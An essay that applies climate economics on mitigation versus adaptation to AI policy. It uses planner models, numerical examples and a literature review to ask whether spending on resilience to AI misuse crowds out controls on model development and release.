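# Does spending on adaptation to AI crowd out controls on its development and diffusion? Lessons from climate economics

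## Climate policy's two responses and their AI counterparts

Climate policy consists of two broad responses, mitigation and adaptation. Mitigation cuts greenhouse gas emissions so that less warming occurs. Adaptation reduces the harm from a given amount of warming, for example through flood defences or a change of crops. Since at least the early 2000s, economists have asked whether a country that gets better at living with warming will, or should, do less to prevent it. They call it crowding out when a rise in one activity causes a fall in another.

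Society can respond to artificial intelligence in two similar ways. Governments and companies can limit which AI capabilities developers build, who gets them and on what terms, through development and diffusion controls ("controls" for short). They can also prepare society for capabilities that spread anyway, for example by hardening computer networks or stockpiling vaccines. This is adaptation to AI. Resilience is a society's capacity to adapt to harm, withstand it and recover from it. Spending on resilience has begun, which again raises the climate economists' question of whether such spending weakens the case for controls or the political pressure behind them.

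Coastal flooding in Europe is an example of how the two climate responses interact. *Adapting to rising coastal flood risk in the EU under climate change* (Vousdoukas, Mentaschi and colleagues, 2020), a report for the European Commission, estimates yearly coastal flood damage in the EU and the UK in 2100. The damage was €1.4 billion a year at the time of the report. The report compares a high-emissions future with one of moderate mitigation, first with existing coastal defences and then with dykes built to the height that gives each stretch of coast the largest net benefit.

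| Yearly flood damage in 2100 | Existing dykes | Raised dykes |
|---|---|---|
| High emissions | €239 billion | €23 billion |
| Moderate mitigation | €111 billion | €12 billion |
| Damage that mitigation prevents | €128 billion | €11 billion |

Either response helps on its own, and damage is lowest with both. But mitigation prevents €128 billion of damage a year behind the old dykes and only €11 billion behind the new ones. The new dykes are also cheap, at an average of €1.9 billion a year under high emissions and €1.3 billion under moderate mitigation. If coastal floods up to 2100 were the only concern, the dykes would remove most of the reason to cut emissions. Warming also does damage far from any coast, and the sea will keep rising after 2100, but the worry about crowding out stems from this drop in the benefit of mitigation.

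### From an AI system to its damage

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives the most developed account of adaptation to AI. It divides the path from an AI system to the damage it causes into five steps. Someone develops a capability. The capability diffuses as users gain access to it. Someone uses it in a way that could cause harm, on purpose or by accident. An initial harm follows. That harm leads to a wider impact, which can be measured, for example, in lives, money or damage to national security.

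Controls, which the paper calls "capability-modifying interventions", act on development and diffusion. Adaptation acts on use, initial harm and impact. The paper defines it as reducing expected harm while "holding fixed which AI capabilities are created and how they diffuse".

Their running example is spear phishing, in which a criminal sends a deceptive message tailored to its recipient. Suppose a criminal wants access to an arms manufacturer's files and uses a general-purpose AI model to write the emails. At the development link, the company that builds the model could train it to refuse such requests, or decline to build a model with the dangerous ability. At the diffusion link, the company could keep the model on its own servers, give customers access only through an interface it supervises, and cut off those who break the rules.

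If the criminal has a capable model anyway, the next option is to prevent its harmful use. Bernardi and colleagues call this avoidance. The manufacturer can make its staff's names and contact details harder to find, so the criminal has less information for tailoring a message. The state can threaten prosecution. Although a prison sentence comes after the crime, Bernardi and colleagues count it as avoidance because the threat of one can deter the criminal from trying.

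Defence assumes the emails will be sent and tries to stop them from succeeding. The manufacturer trains its staff to spot fakes, installs software that flags suspicious messages, and lets only a few people open the most sensitive files, each time with a colleague's approval. Remedy begins once the criminal has gained access. If the criminal plans to sell weapon designs to a foreign state, false documents planted on the servers make the stolen files less useful to the buyer. For the more common case of a financial scam, Bernardi's companion essay, *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, suggests insurance or compensation for the victims.

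A large part of the case for adaptation is that every measure from avoidance onwards works whichever model the criminal used. Controls have to reach every developer, and the number of capable developers grows as training gets cheaper. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020; two years later the firm Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3. Small teams can also cheaply strip the safeguards from an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run), and Meta's Llama leaked a week after the company began sharing it with researchers. Controls also restrict legitimate uses, since a model that refuses to write persuasive personal emails is less useful to honest customers.

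The authors draw the climate comparison themselves in the paper's first footnote. Controls address a risk at its source, as emission cuts do, while adaptation adjusts society to the risk that remains. *Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) uses the nuclear bomb as its main metaphor but concludes that climate change is a better one, because the danger from widely available models builds gradually out of many self-interested choices.

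The comparison is loose in places. A tonne of carbon dioxide causes the same warming whoever emits it, but the harm from a model depends on who holds it and what they want. People who misuse AI can also adjust to defences, as when a criminal rewrites an email to get past a spam filter, whereas the sea does not adjust to a dyke. Bernardi and colleagues add that AI's part in causing harm is often far more indirect and unpredictable than that of greenhouse gases. A bigger difficulty for the present question is that the words "holding fixed" separate the two kinds of policy by assuming that diffusion stays the same when adaptation improves, and whether it does so in politics is in dispute.

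### Measures on the border

Some measures fit both categories. One is staged release, in which a company gives a new model to a small group first and to wider groups later. Bernardi and colleagues list it both among the controls on diffusion and among their recommendations for carrying out adaptation, because the delay gives society more time to prepare. Staged release is a control because it changes who has a capability and when, but its purpose is to allow adaptation during the delay, which the policy researcher Helen Toner calls an adaptation buffer in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. Adaptation and this particular control could therefore easily increase together, though better defences might also persuade a company to skip the stages.

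DNA synthesis screening is adaptation on these definitions, although it looks like a control. Firms that make DNA to order check the requested sequences and flag dangerous ones before making them. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), to which more than 100 experts contributed, counts screening as a resilience measure against AI-enabled biological attacks. Screening restricts access to DNA, not AI, so a would-be attacker with the best biology model in the world could still fail to obtain the sequence. In the scheme above this is avoidance, because it denies the attacker a resource that the attack requires. A government that made screening compulsory and then relaxed its limits on biology models would therefore have replaced a control with adaptation, even if the total number of prohibitions stayed the same.

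Defences against the loss of human control to AI decision-makers are harder to classify. Bernardi and colleagues include among them investment in making AI systems act as people wish even where people cannot supervise them effectively. But much of that work alters the systems themselves, and by the paper's own definition an intervention that alters a system's capabilities or outputs is a control. It therefore seems better to classify the work as a control. Otherwise a company could appear to have increased society's adaptation by moving money from one safety team to another.

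Mitigation and adaptation also overlap in climate policy. In *Scoping study*, a review for the British government of how to model the two responses together, Warren, Benzie and colleagues (2012) note that new forests absorb carbon and steady soil and water supplies, while air conditioning protects people from heat but adds to emissions. They report that such overlaps are thought to be small overall. That is doubtful for AI, because software that finds security flaws for defenders to fix also finds them for attackers, and Bengio and colleagues warn that defensive research can strengthen offence. Climate change and AI can also affect each other directly. *Power Couple?* (2026) models a world that uses AI to adapt to warming, in which climate damage speeds up the growth of computing and raises emissions unless the electricity is carbon-free.

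The word "resilience" makes the boundary even less clear because it is used in different ways. Bernardi and colleagues use it to mean the capacity to keep repeating a cycle of assessing risks, choosing responses, carrying them out and measuring whether they worked. Bengio and colleagues include resisting, absorbing and recovering from shocks. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025), which sets out to measure resilience, draws on development studies, where some scholars trace it to a society's stocks of human, social, financial and other capital. A budget line labelled "AI resilience" could therefore cover spending as varied as spam filters and schools.

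### Two meanings of "complement"

Bernardi and colleagues call adaptation a complement to controls, and Bengio and colleagues say that resilience complements technical safeguards. But "complement" has two meanings, so these descriptions do not rule out one response displacing the other.

In climate science and policy, it usually means "use both". The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, uses it this way in *Future Pathways for Adaptation, Mitigation and Sustainable Development*. Part of the reasoning is that emission cuts have little influence on the climate of the next few decades, so only adaptation can help in that period, while unrestrained warming will later push societies towards the limits of what they can adapt to.

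Economists use a different test. They call adaptation and mitigation complements if cheaper adaptation raises the best level of mitigation, and substitutes if it lowers it. For example, a household in a cold country needs both heating and insulation, so policymakers would call them complements. But when insulation gets cheaper, the household insulates more and burns less fuel, so economists would call them substitutes.

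Ingham, Ma and Ulph (2013), in *Can adaptation and mitigation be complements?*, compare the two meanings of complementarity. They accept that the best policy will usually include both responses, and that worse expected damage should increase both. But when they apply the price test to a range of economic models, they find that mitigation and adaptation are generally substitutes. The two can be complements in a special case, where the cost of adapting depends on how much mitigation has been done.

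Their second concession matters for anyone who looks for crowding out in real budgets. Suppose a frightening new model appears, and a government spends more on cyber defence and tightens its release rules in the same year. The two changes together don't show whether the spending crowded out controls, because alarm about the model may have caused both, and the rules might have been tighter still without the new defences.

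Watkiss, Benzie and Klein (2015), in *The complementarity and comparability of climate change adaptation and mitigation*, found that the two meanings divide by discipline. Much of the economic literature reports that the responses are substitutes at the global level. The scientific literature considers them complementary "in policy terms", because they address different risks at different times and places. At national and local level, the review found more scope for complementarity, but also possible conflicts and enough practical barriers that joint action is unlikely to happen by itself. An earlier review by Warren and colleagues, which all three co-wrote, calls mitigation and adaptation complementary strategies, yet says that if adaptation got cheaper, "it would be rational to adapt more and mitigate less". These statements are consistent because "complementary" is used there in the policy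 sense, not the economic one. The definition of complementarity in the IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) is too broad to help much here, since it covers any case in which the outcome of one response "supplements or depends on" the outcome of the other.

In the AI paper, Bernardi and colleagues clearly use "complement" to mean "use both". They write in an appendix that their main fear is that readers will take the paper as a call to de-emphasise controls. Yet two of their arguments imply substitution. The first is that society should adapt more because controls are becoming less feasible. In other words, when one response becomes harder to implement, the best level of the other rises. The second is that, without adaptation, the main way to avoid unacceptable harm from open-weight models is to restrict their release, whereas adaptation offers a way to keep more of the openness. That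 is a case for looser controls than would otherwise make sense. These arguments don't make the paper inconsistent, but they show that calling adaptation a "complement" is no guarantee that controls will stay where they are.

Others present the two as alternatives. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make resilience the overarching approach to catastrophic risk and argue that drastic intervention based on the difficulty of controlling superintelligent AI would make matters much worse. Their follow-up for the institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, argues that policymakers must either invest heavily in resilience or end up with extraordinary measures, such as limits on the spread of AI, that are more onerous and less effective. On this view, resilience should displace many controls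 as soon as possible.

### Four ways adaptation could displace controls

Adaptation lowers marginal damage, the extra harm from one more unit of emissions or of AI diffusion. A single planner with good information, authority over the whole problem and no elections to win would therefore choose a looser limit. The economist Richard Tol called adaptation and mitigation "policy substitutes" in this sense in *Adaptation and mitigation* (2005). For AI, if filters caught nearly all fraudulent email, the planner might let model developers guard less strictly against phishing.

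No such planner exists, and separate countries have different motives. Emission cuts benefit the whole world, while a dyke protects mainly the country that builds it. A country with good dykes has less to fear from emissions, including its own, so it has less reason to cut them or to bargain for a treaty. It can free ride, benefiting from other countries' cuts without sharing the cost. Similarly, a state that has secured its own hospitals and power grid might let its companies publish an AI model that criminals then use to attack hospitals in neighbouring countries.

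Adaptation could also crowd out controls through public opinion. People who believe that something protects them may take more risks or demand less prevention, which economists call moral hazard. *Power Couple?* refers to concerns about an "adaptation moral hazard" in climate policy, and climate campaigners long distrusted talk of adaptation for much the same reason. Because the effect depends on belief, a resilience programme that protects nobody could still reassure voters, and an AI company could point to it when a legislature considers regulation. Bernardi and colleagues raise a similar concern when they say that successful adaptation should not give developers free rein to take risky decisions. Adaptation might also increase support for controls, if preparing for a danger makes it seem more real.

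Finally, adaptation can divert money and official attention even if nobody's opinion of the risk changes. An official who spends the year on a media-literacy campaign cannot spend it drafting release rules. Warren and colleagues doubt that this matters much for climate. They argue that mitigation and adaptation do not draw on a single budget, since a steelmaker's spending on cleaner furnaces takes nothing from a water company's drought plan, and public money for either also competes with spending on schools and armies. The IPCC noted in 2007 that researchers had not studied the competition for a finite budget in much detail. Competition for resources may be more of a problem in AI policy if the same few specialists test models, advise on legislation and plan for emergencies.

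These routes are separate enough that evidence about one is of little use for judging the others. For example, if a survey finds that reading about sea walls does not weaken voters' support for carbon taxes, that does not show how a treasury will spend its budget or how a country will act at a summit.

Displacement can be the right choice, because controls have drawbacks. Limiting the information about viruses available from AI models may hinder a terrorist, but it also hinders students and the scientists who fight disease. If screening and vaccines do reduce the danger, keeping the limit unchanged sacrifices benefits for little gain in safety, and the single planner is right to relax it. Relaxing it is a mistake when the danger has not fallen enough to justify the change, as when voters trust a programme that does not work, or when the danger has fallen at home but the harm occurs abroad.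 The first mistake would be easy to make with AI at present, because Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence on how well most resilience measures work against AI risks.

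## Why cheaper adaptation usually lowers the best level of control

The single planner is fictional, but any displacement such a planner chooses is correct by definition, so it gives a standard for judging what real governments do. Climate economists routinely reason this way. The IPCC noted in 2007 that cost-benefit studies weigh the cost of mitigation against the cost of adaptation plus any remaining damage. Its example was a 2001 study by the economist William Nordhaus of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on emissions. By that standard, the original treaty was too strict, and the version that went ahead without the United States was too lax.

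### The planner's problem

Let m be the share of the damage that mitigation prevents, and a the share of the rest that adaptation prevents. If D is the damage with neither policy, the damage that remains is

D(1 − m)(1 − a).

Both policies get more expensive the further they go. The first emission cuts close wasteful power stations, while later ones have to deal with aircraft and cement. A simple way to capture this is to let mitigation cost cₘm²/2 and adaptation cost cₐa²/2, so that the price of one more unit rises steadily. The planner then chooses m and a to make this total as small as possible:

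D(1 − m)(1 − a) + cₘm²/2 + cₐa²/2.

At the best point, a little more of either policy costs exactly as much as it saves. A little more mitigation costs cₘm per unit. It saves D(1 − a) per unit, which is the damage that would have got past the adaptation. The same reasoning applies to adaptation, so the planner has two equations to solve:

cₘm = D(1 − a)

cₐa = D(1 − m)

These equations give a true minimum if cₘcₐ is larger than D², which holds for all the numbers below. The right-hand side of the mitigation equation is the benefit of further mitigation, and it shrinks as a grows. This gives the main result, that anything that raises a without changing D or cₘ lowers the best m.

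If D = 1 and both cost parameters are 2, the equations become 2m = 1 − a and 2a = 1 − m, which give m = a = 1/3. If engineers then find a cheaper way to build flood defences and cₐ falls to 1.25, the adaptation equation becomes 1.25a = 1 − m, while the mitigation equation still gives m = (1 − a)/2. Substituting the second into the first gives 0.75a = 0.5, so a rises to 2/3 and m falls to 1/6. The planner has cut mitigation in half, but the remaining damage still drops from 0.44 to 0.28.

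A rise in the danger, by contrast, can increase both policies even though they are substitutes. If both costs stay at 2 and D rises to 1.5, perhaps because scientists discover that warming is worse than they thought, then 2m = 1.5(1 − a). Since the two policies cost the same, m = a. That gives 3.5m = 1.5, so both rise to 3/7. The policies are still substitutes because the formula for damage has not changed.

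| Case | D | cₐ | Best m | Best a | Damage left | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| Cheaper adaptation | 1 | 1.25 | 1/6 | 2/3 | 0.28 | 0.58 |
| Greater danger | 1.5 | 2 | 3/7 | 3/7 | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Greater danger and slightly cheaper adaptation | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1/3 | 5/9 | 0.44 | 0.83 |

The bottom row shows why crowding out is hard to spot in real budgets. Danger has risen and adaptation has become a little cheaper at the same time. At the old price of adaptation, the greater danger would have raised mitigation from 1/3 to 3/7. Instead, mitigation stayed at 1/3, so the lower price displaced the difference. A budget would show only that mitigation was unchanged and adaptation had grown by two thirds.

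When adaptation gets cheaper, the planner in this example gains little by relaxing mitigation. Keeping m at 1/3 and adjusting only adaptation lowers the total cost from 0.67 to 0.60, and relaxing mitigation as well lowers it to 0.58. So four fifths of the gain from cheaper adaptation comes without any change to mitigation. The exact fraction depends on the numbers, but a modest departure from the best level of a policy usually raises the total cost only slightly, because near that level the last units of the policy are worth about what they cost. A government that is unsure whether to relax its controls therefore loses relatively little by waiting, unless the old level is now very far from the best one.

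The reasoning extends beyond the squares and simple fractions in the example. For any damage function, if the two policies have separate costs, they are substitutes when more adaptation reduces the damage that one more unit of mitigation would prevent. In calculus, the test is the sign of the cross-derivative of damage, ∂²D/∂m∂a. The policies are substitutes if it is positive and complements if it is negative, and if it is zero, neither affects the best level of the other. In the example it equals D, which is positive.

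### Why substitution is the general case

Ingham and colleagues reached the same result with their range of models, apart from one special case. They first circulated the result in 2005, in a working paper of the Tyndall Centre, a British climate research group. Fodha and Yamagami (2025), in *Mitigation or adaptation to climate change?*, say the finding holds in almost all economic models of climate change.

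Cheaper mitigation also usually lowers the best level of adaptation. Ingham and colleagues define complements by what happens when mitigation, rather than adaptation, gets cheaper. In the example above, if cₘ fell to 1.25 and cₐ stayed at 2, m would rise to 2/3 and a would fall to 1/6. So if a developer found a cheap safeguard for open-weight models that nobody could remove, the planner would spend less on spam filters and emergency plans.

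Adaptation and control are often substitutes because protective measures tend to work in layers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* recommends resilience as part of "defence in depth", which uses several measures so that society does not depend on any one of them. Suppose a model's safeguards stop 90 of every 100 attempted attacks, and security software at the target stops half of the rest. The software then prevents five successful attacks, but it would prevent 50 if the developer removed the safeguards. This is a good argument for having both layers, especially if either might fail, but it also means that each layer is worth less when the other works well.

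In Fodha and Yamagami's own model, adaptation and mitigation can be either complements or substitutes. People in the model live for two periods. When young, they divide their wages between savings and mitigation, such as insulating a house, and the government uses taxes to build adaptation, such as dams. In a country with little capital, adaptation and mitigation are complements if the government's subsidy for mitigation is low and substitutes if it is high. However, the model largely excludes the mechanism behind the planner's result, because it assumes that quality of life depends on pollution and adaptation in a multiplicative form under which a larger stock of dams does not change how much consumption a household will give up for cleaner air. Fodha and Yamagami point out that public adaptation has no direct effect on the private decision to mitigate, and the two interact only through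 taxes, savings and growth. Their finding is better read as evidence that the way a government pays for adaptation can matter than as evidence that dams leave the benefit of emission cuts intact.

### Lowering the odds of harm and lowering its size

The planner's problem can also be read as one of risk, which suits AI better because much of the concern is about attacks and accidents that may or may not happen. Kane and Shogren (2000), in *Linking Adaptation and Mitigation in Climate Change Policy*, treat climate change as an "endogenous risk", meaning a risk that people can alter. In this approach, mitigation lowers the probability of a bad climate state, and adaptation lowers its severity. The expected damage is the probability times the severity. In the formula above, 1 − m can stand for the probability and D(1 − a) for the severity. All the results then carry over, so preventing an event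 is worth less when adaptation has reduced the harm it would do.

Kane and Shogren warn that governments often neglect this link, and that policies designed without it can undermine one another. The IPCC's *Adaptation and Mitigation Costs and the Linkages between Them*, part of its third assessment in 2001, explains one way this happens. People adapt, by changing crops or moving house, whether or not the government plans for it. A government that ignores this when it sets mitigation policy is likely to spend more than necessary without reducing risk any further.

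The distinction between the probability and the size of a loss comes from the economics of insurance. In *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection*, Ehrlich and Becker (1972) called spending that makes a loss less likely "self-protection" and spending that makes it smaller "self-insurance". In an example from Brookings' *Back to the future*, a commentary on climate resilience, a family whose house might flood can self-insure by building it on stilts or self-protect by moving away from the area.

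Climate policy, however, counts moving house as adaptation, even though it changes the family's odds of being flooded. Mitigation and adaptation match self-protection and self-insurance only if the bad event is the warming itself, not the flood in a particular street. The same problem arises with AI. The measures that Bernardi and colleagues call avoidance, such as the threat of prosecution, make an attack less likely without changing the spread of AI. Controls on AI also make an attack less likely, so both are self-protection in Ehrlich and Becker's terms.

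Two policies that both act on the probability of harm can be substitutes or complements, depending on how they combine, as Peter (2024) notes in *The economics of self-protection*, a survey of the field. If a model's refusals and the threat of prison each discourage a share of the same would-be criminals, the layered arithmetic applies and they are substitutes. If refusals stop only amateurs, who have no other model to use, and the threat of prison stops only professionals, who have a career to lose, then neither affects the value of the other. A resilience programme therefore weakens the case for a control only to the extent that both deal with the same danger, so better email filters don't justify relaxing limits on biology models.

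Risk aversion is a more serious complication. The planner above minimises the average cost, but people and governments often care especially about the worst outcomes. Prevention can make the worst outcome slightly worse, because the money is gone even if the disaster still happens. A more cautious person may therefore spend more on self-insurance but less on self-protection, as Brookings explains. For the same reason, Ehrlich and Becker could find that market insurance is a substitute for self-insurance but may complement self-protection.

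Adaptation could encourage prevention in the same way, by making it less painful to have paid for prevention that failed. The standard model in Peter's survey shows when this happens. A person with wealth w spends e on prevention and then suffers a loss ℓ with probability p(e). If u is the value the person places on wealth, expected wellbeing is

p(e)·u(w − e − ℓ) + (1 − p(e))·u(w − e).

If adaptation reduces ℓ at no cost, the person gains less from avoiding the loss, which is a reason to spend less on prevention. But a dollar also matters less to the person after the loss than it did when ℓ was larger, so spending it on prevention sacrifices less wellbeing. Taking derivatives shows that the person increases prevention if −p′/p, the proportional fall in probability from one more dollar of prevention, is smaller than −u″/u′, the usual measure of risk aversion, evaluated at wealth after the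 loss.

With logarithmic utility, a common assumption under which every doubling of wealth is worth the same, partial protection can fail to lower the best level of prevention only if the loss would take more than about 63% of a person's remaining wealth. Fraudulent emails and most cyberattacks cause far smaller losses for a country, which can spread them over millions of people. For a catastrophe that would ruin most of an economy, though, it is not safe to assume that partial protection lowers the best level of prevention.

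### Adding the benefits of AI

In the examples so far, adaptation has not changed the cost of mitigation. More adaptation may lead policymakers to choose less mitigation, but they stay on the same cost curve. The IPCC's 2001 text distinguishes this from a second possibility, that adaptation shifts the curve itself. Flood defences, for instance, change how people use land, which changes prices and the cost of mitigation in the area.

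For AI this second possibility deserves more attention, because much of the cost of a control is the good use that it prevents. It helps to put those benefits into the problem directly. Let d be the amount of diffusion that the planner allows, so that less diffusion means tighter control. Let B(d, a) be the benefit of AI to society and D(d, a) the damage it does, both of which may depend on adaptation. For a given level of adaptation, the planner chooses d to make

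B(d, a) − D(d, a)

as large as possible. Write MB for the benefit of one more unit of diffusion and MD for the damage from it. The planner allows more diffusion until MB = MD.

Now let adaptation improve a little. MB and MD may both change, and the old level of diffusion is no longer the best one. If MB now exceeds MD at that level, the planner should allow more, and if MD exceeds MB, less. The size of the adjustment is

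change in best d per unit of a = (∂MB/∂a − ∂MD/∂a) ÷ (∂MD/∂d − ∂MB/∂d).

The denominator is positive at any true maximum, because past that point further diffusion adds more damage than benefit. The sign of the effect therefore depends on the numerator. Adaptation normally lowers the marginal damage, so ∂MD/∂a is negative and the best level of diffusion rises. Better adaptation would reduce that level only if it also lowered the marginal benefit, and by more than it lowered the marginal damage.

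In climate policy, adaptation hardly changes the marginal benefit of emissions. A tonne of coal yields the same electricity whether or not there is a dyke at the coast. There are exceptions, such as air conditioning, which makes another unit of electricity more valuable in a hot summer. But for most adaptation the planner can treat ∂MB/∂a as zero, and the result from the earlier example holds.

Bernardi and colleagues argue for adaptation to AI partly because better protection lets society keep more models open and benefit from them. Open release has already led to harm, including fake sexual images of real people and AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. But they write that it can also stimulate innovation, spread decision-making power, limit market concentration and let outsiders examine the models.

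This argument makes substitution stronger for AI than for climate, but by less than it first seems, because part of it restates the fall in marginal damage. DNA synthesis screening makes a model's answer to a virology student less dangerous to give, but no more useful to the student. The student benefits because the planner responds by relaxing the control. The formula already includes that response, so adding the student's benefit as a separate effect would count it twice.

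Adaptation adds something new only when it makes AI more valuable to use at a given level of diffusion. Bernardi and colleagues mention that adaptation can include seizing opportunities, although their paper concentrates on harm. Some of their recommendations plausibly reduce harm and increase the benefits of AI. AI literacy lessons help office workers recognise fake messages and get more out of genuine tools. A hospital that hires staff to repair its software is harder to attack, and it also gains more from a new model that finds security flaws, because someone is there to fix them.

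Let diffusion be d = 1 − m, where m is the level of control, and let cₘm²/2 be the benefits people lose when controls hold diffusion back. In the numerical example, cheaper adaptation reduced cₐ from 2 to 1.25, and the best level of control fell from 1/3 to 1/6. Suppose the same advance also made AI more useful, raising cₘ from 2 to 3. The best level of control would then fall further, to 1/11, because limiting diffusion would mean losing more benefits.

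Some adaptation raises the best level of control. Bernardi and colleagues list, as a defence against loss of control, rules that require a human to oversee high-stakes decisions. If a doctor has to check every diagnosis that an AI system makes, the hospital is safer but saves less labour with each system it installs. In the example, if cₘ fell from 2 to 1.4 while cₐ fell to 1.25, the two effects would cancel and control would stay at 1/3. If cₘ fell to 1.2, control would rise to 1/2. Better adaptation would then lead to less diffusion, which seems most likely for measures that burden every use of AI, good or bad. Spam filters, vaccines and DNA screening mostly leave legitimate users of AI alone, so adaptation to cybercrime and biological attacks is likely to substitute for control.

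In a recent model of open-weight release, different kinds of release can also substitute for one another. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) compares four policies: releasing the weights with minimal restrictions, releasing them with safeguards, giving them to defenders first and to everyone later, and keeping access under permanent control. Each is best under some conditions. At moderate levels of misuse, open release with safeguards is best. At higher levels, giving defenders the weights first is better. Even then, eventual release beats permanent control because wide access is valuable enough for defence.

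When the extra loss from releasing weights with minimal restrictions rises, the share of cases in which that policy is best falls from 11.4% to 2.2%, while the share for permanently controlled access only falls from 19.1% to 17.7%. By the same reasoning, defences that reduce this loss would make it best to drop the safeguards on open weights much more often, but would barely change how often it is best to keep a model closed. So if better defences displace any control in this setting, it is likely to be the safeguards on models that developers were going to release anyway.

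### When relaxing controls is a mistake

The planner is right to relax a control if the protection works and is already in place, and if the planner counts everyone who might be harmed. Even then, the argument for relaxing it applies only to harm that adaptation reduces.

Suppose first that the protection is weaker than the planner believes. In the example, the planner expects cheaper adaptation to prevent 2/3 of the damage that gets past the controls, and so cuts m from 1/3 to 1/6. In fact it prevents only 1/3, as the old adaptation did. The remaining damage is then 5/6 × 2/3, or about 0.56, up from 0.44 before the change. The world is less safe despite spending more on adaptation, because the planner cut mitigation in exchange for protection that the extra spending did not provide.

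If the planner knows that the effect of the new adaptation measures is uncertain, the best response is to lower mitigation only partway. If adaptation is equally likely to prevent 1/3 or 2/3 of the damage, it prevents 1/2 on average, and the mitigation equation gives m = 1/4. A planner who especially fears large losses, or who could not reverse the decision later, would have reason to keep m higher.

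In the planner's problem, a is the share of damage that adaptation prevents, not the amount governments have spent on it or the number of programmes they have announced. A company that trains its staff to recognise fraudulent emails has raised a only if the staff then fall for fewer of them. This distinction matters for AI because there is still little evidence on how well resilience measures work. The planner's result gives a reason to loosen controls when there is evidence that adaptation is preventing more damage, but hardly any reason when the only change is a new resilience fund.

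Good adaptation measures can also go unused. In *International Cooperation on Climate Change Adaptation from an Economic Perspective*, de Bruin, Dellink and Tol (2009) studied this with a version of RICE, a model that divides the world economy into regions. Most climate models include adaptation only implicitly, in their estimates of damage. They made it an explicit choice and found that the best path for mitigation changed only when adaptation fell short of its best level.

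In the simple example, with both cost parameters at 2, the best plan has m = a = 1/3. If nobody builds the defences, a is 0 and the mitigation equation gives m = 1/2. The planner should therefore set mitigation according to the adaptation that people will actually carry out. If a security update would protect every hospital but half never install it, controls on AI models that attackers could use against hospitals should reflect the half that remain exposed.

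This gap probably exists because, as Tol pointed out in *Adaptation and mitigation*, different people carry out the two policies, at different scales. With AI, a developer decides whether to release a model, while hospitals, banks and households pay for most of the defences. Each considers its own costs and losses, and may ignore everyone else's.

*The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) works out what this implies for a firm that profits from deploying AI but becomes more exposed to cyberattacks as it does so. The firm chooses how much to spend on defence. A regulator can set the level of deployment, α, but cannot dictate the spending. Each unit of deployment brings a benefit of θ + μ, where θ is the capability of the AI, less a cost that rises as deployment grows. It also puts λθ at risk from an attack, and outsiders lose e dollars for every dollar that the firm loses. The firm spends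 money on defence only if λθ is greater than 1. When it does, the level of deployment that is best for society works out as

α = θ + μ + 1 − (2 + e)√(λθ).

If θ = 4, μ = 3 and λ = 1, a firm that ignored outsiders would choose a deployment level of α = 4. The regulator should allow only 3 if outsiders lose half as much as the firm, and only 2 if they lose as much as the firm. Defence still raises the best level of deployment. When outsiders lose half as much as the firm, the best level would be 1 if no defence were possible and is 3 with the defence that the firm chooses to buy. So the planner's result holds here too: better protection justifies more diffusion, but not as much as the firm would like.

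The regulator's main weakness is that limiting deployment, e, cannot make a firm spend on defence. A firm spends on defence only if λθ > 1, and this condition does not depend on e. A firm with little of its own at stake will therefore spend nothing, however much outsiders stand to lose.

The problem is worse when defences protect the firm but not outsiders. In the first example, with D = 1 and cₘ = 2, suppose that half of the damage from an AI model would fall on its developer's customers and half on strangers. The defences protect only the customers, and improving them raises a from 1/3 to 2/3. A planner who counts everyone would lower m from 5/12 to 1/3, a cut of one fifth. A developer who counts only its customers starts at 1/6, which is already too low, and halves its controls to 1/12. The strangers then face more danger, with no better protection. Governments that protect only their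 own citizens have the same incentive. The developer would choose 1/3, as the planner would, if the law also made it pay for the strangers' losses.

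## What numerical climate models find about the mix over time

The planner in the examples so far chooses both policies once. Climate policy runs for decades, and emission cuts and dykes bring benefits at different times. Economists study this timing with integrated assessment models, which combine simple models of the economy and the climate. The economy produces output and emissions, the emissions raise the temperature, and a damage function converts the warming into lost output. In each period a planner divides output between consumption, ordinary investment and emission cuts, using a discount rate to give later years less weight. To make adaptation a separate choice, modellers split the damage function into the gross damage that warming would do if nobody adapted, and the share of it that adaptation removes at a cost.

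Modelers also have to decide how long the protection lasts. Air conditioning or a change of crops helps only in the period when people pay for it. A sea wall protects the coast for decades, although it slowly wears out, and people must build it before the flood.

### Protection that lasts one decade

*AD-DICE* (de Bruin, Dellink and Tol, 2009) builds on DICE, Nordhaus's model of the world as a single region. Every ten years, a planner chooses the share of gross damage to remove through protection, P, which lies between 0 and 1. None of this protection carries over to the next decade. It costs 0.115 × P^3.6 as a share of world output, so removing a third of gross damage costs about 0.2% of output, while removing two thirds costs about 2.7%, twelve times as much. Because costs rise so steeply, the best level of protection stays between 9% and 45% and averages 33%.

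Adaptation lowers the best level of mitigation in this model. The planner avoids some early spending on emission cuts, so the net benefit of mitigation is higher until 2120 and lower afterwards. Mitigation also makes adaptation less valuable, and more so as the climate responds to the cuts. A survey by Bosello, Carraro and De Cian (2011), in *Adapting to climate change*, reports this second effect in a later exercise with AD-DICE. Adaptation spending falls from about 0.26% of world output to 0.15% when the world has to keep greenhouse gases below a set concentration.

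Yet the optimal emission cuts in AD-DICE are almost the same as those in the original DICE, which already assumed that people would adapt as well as possible. Reducing those cuts further because of adaptation would count adaptation twice. The same mistake is possible with AI. A forecast based on recent crime figures of losses from AI-enabled fraud already includes the effect of existing spam filters and bank checks, so only new defences could justify looser controls.

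### Defences that accumulate

Bosello (2008), in *Adaptation, Mitigation and “Green” R&D to Combat Global Climate Change*, used FEEM-RICE, a model with six regions and one planner for the world, in which adaptation is an investment that builds up a stock of defences. When the planner can invest in adaptation, emission cuts are 25% smaller in 2000 and 80% smaller in 2100 than with mitigation alone.

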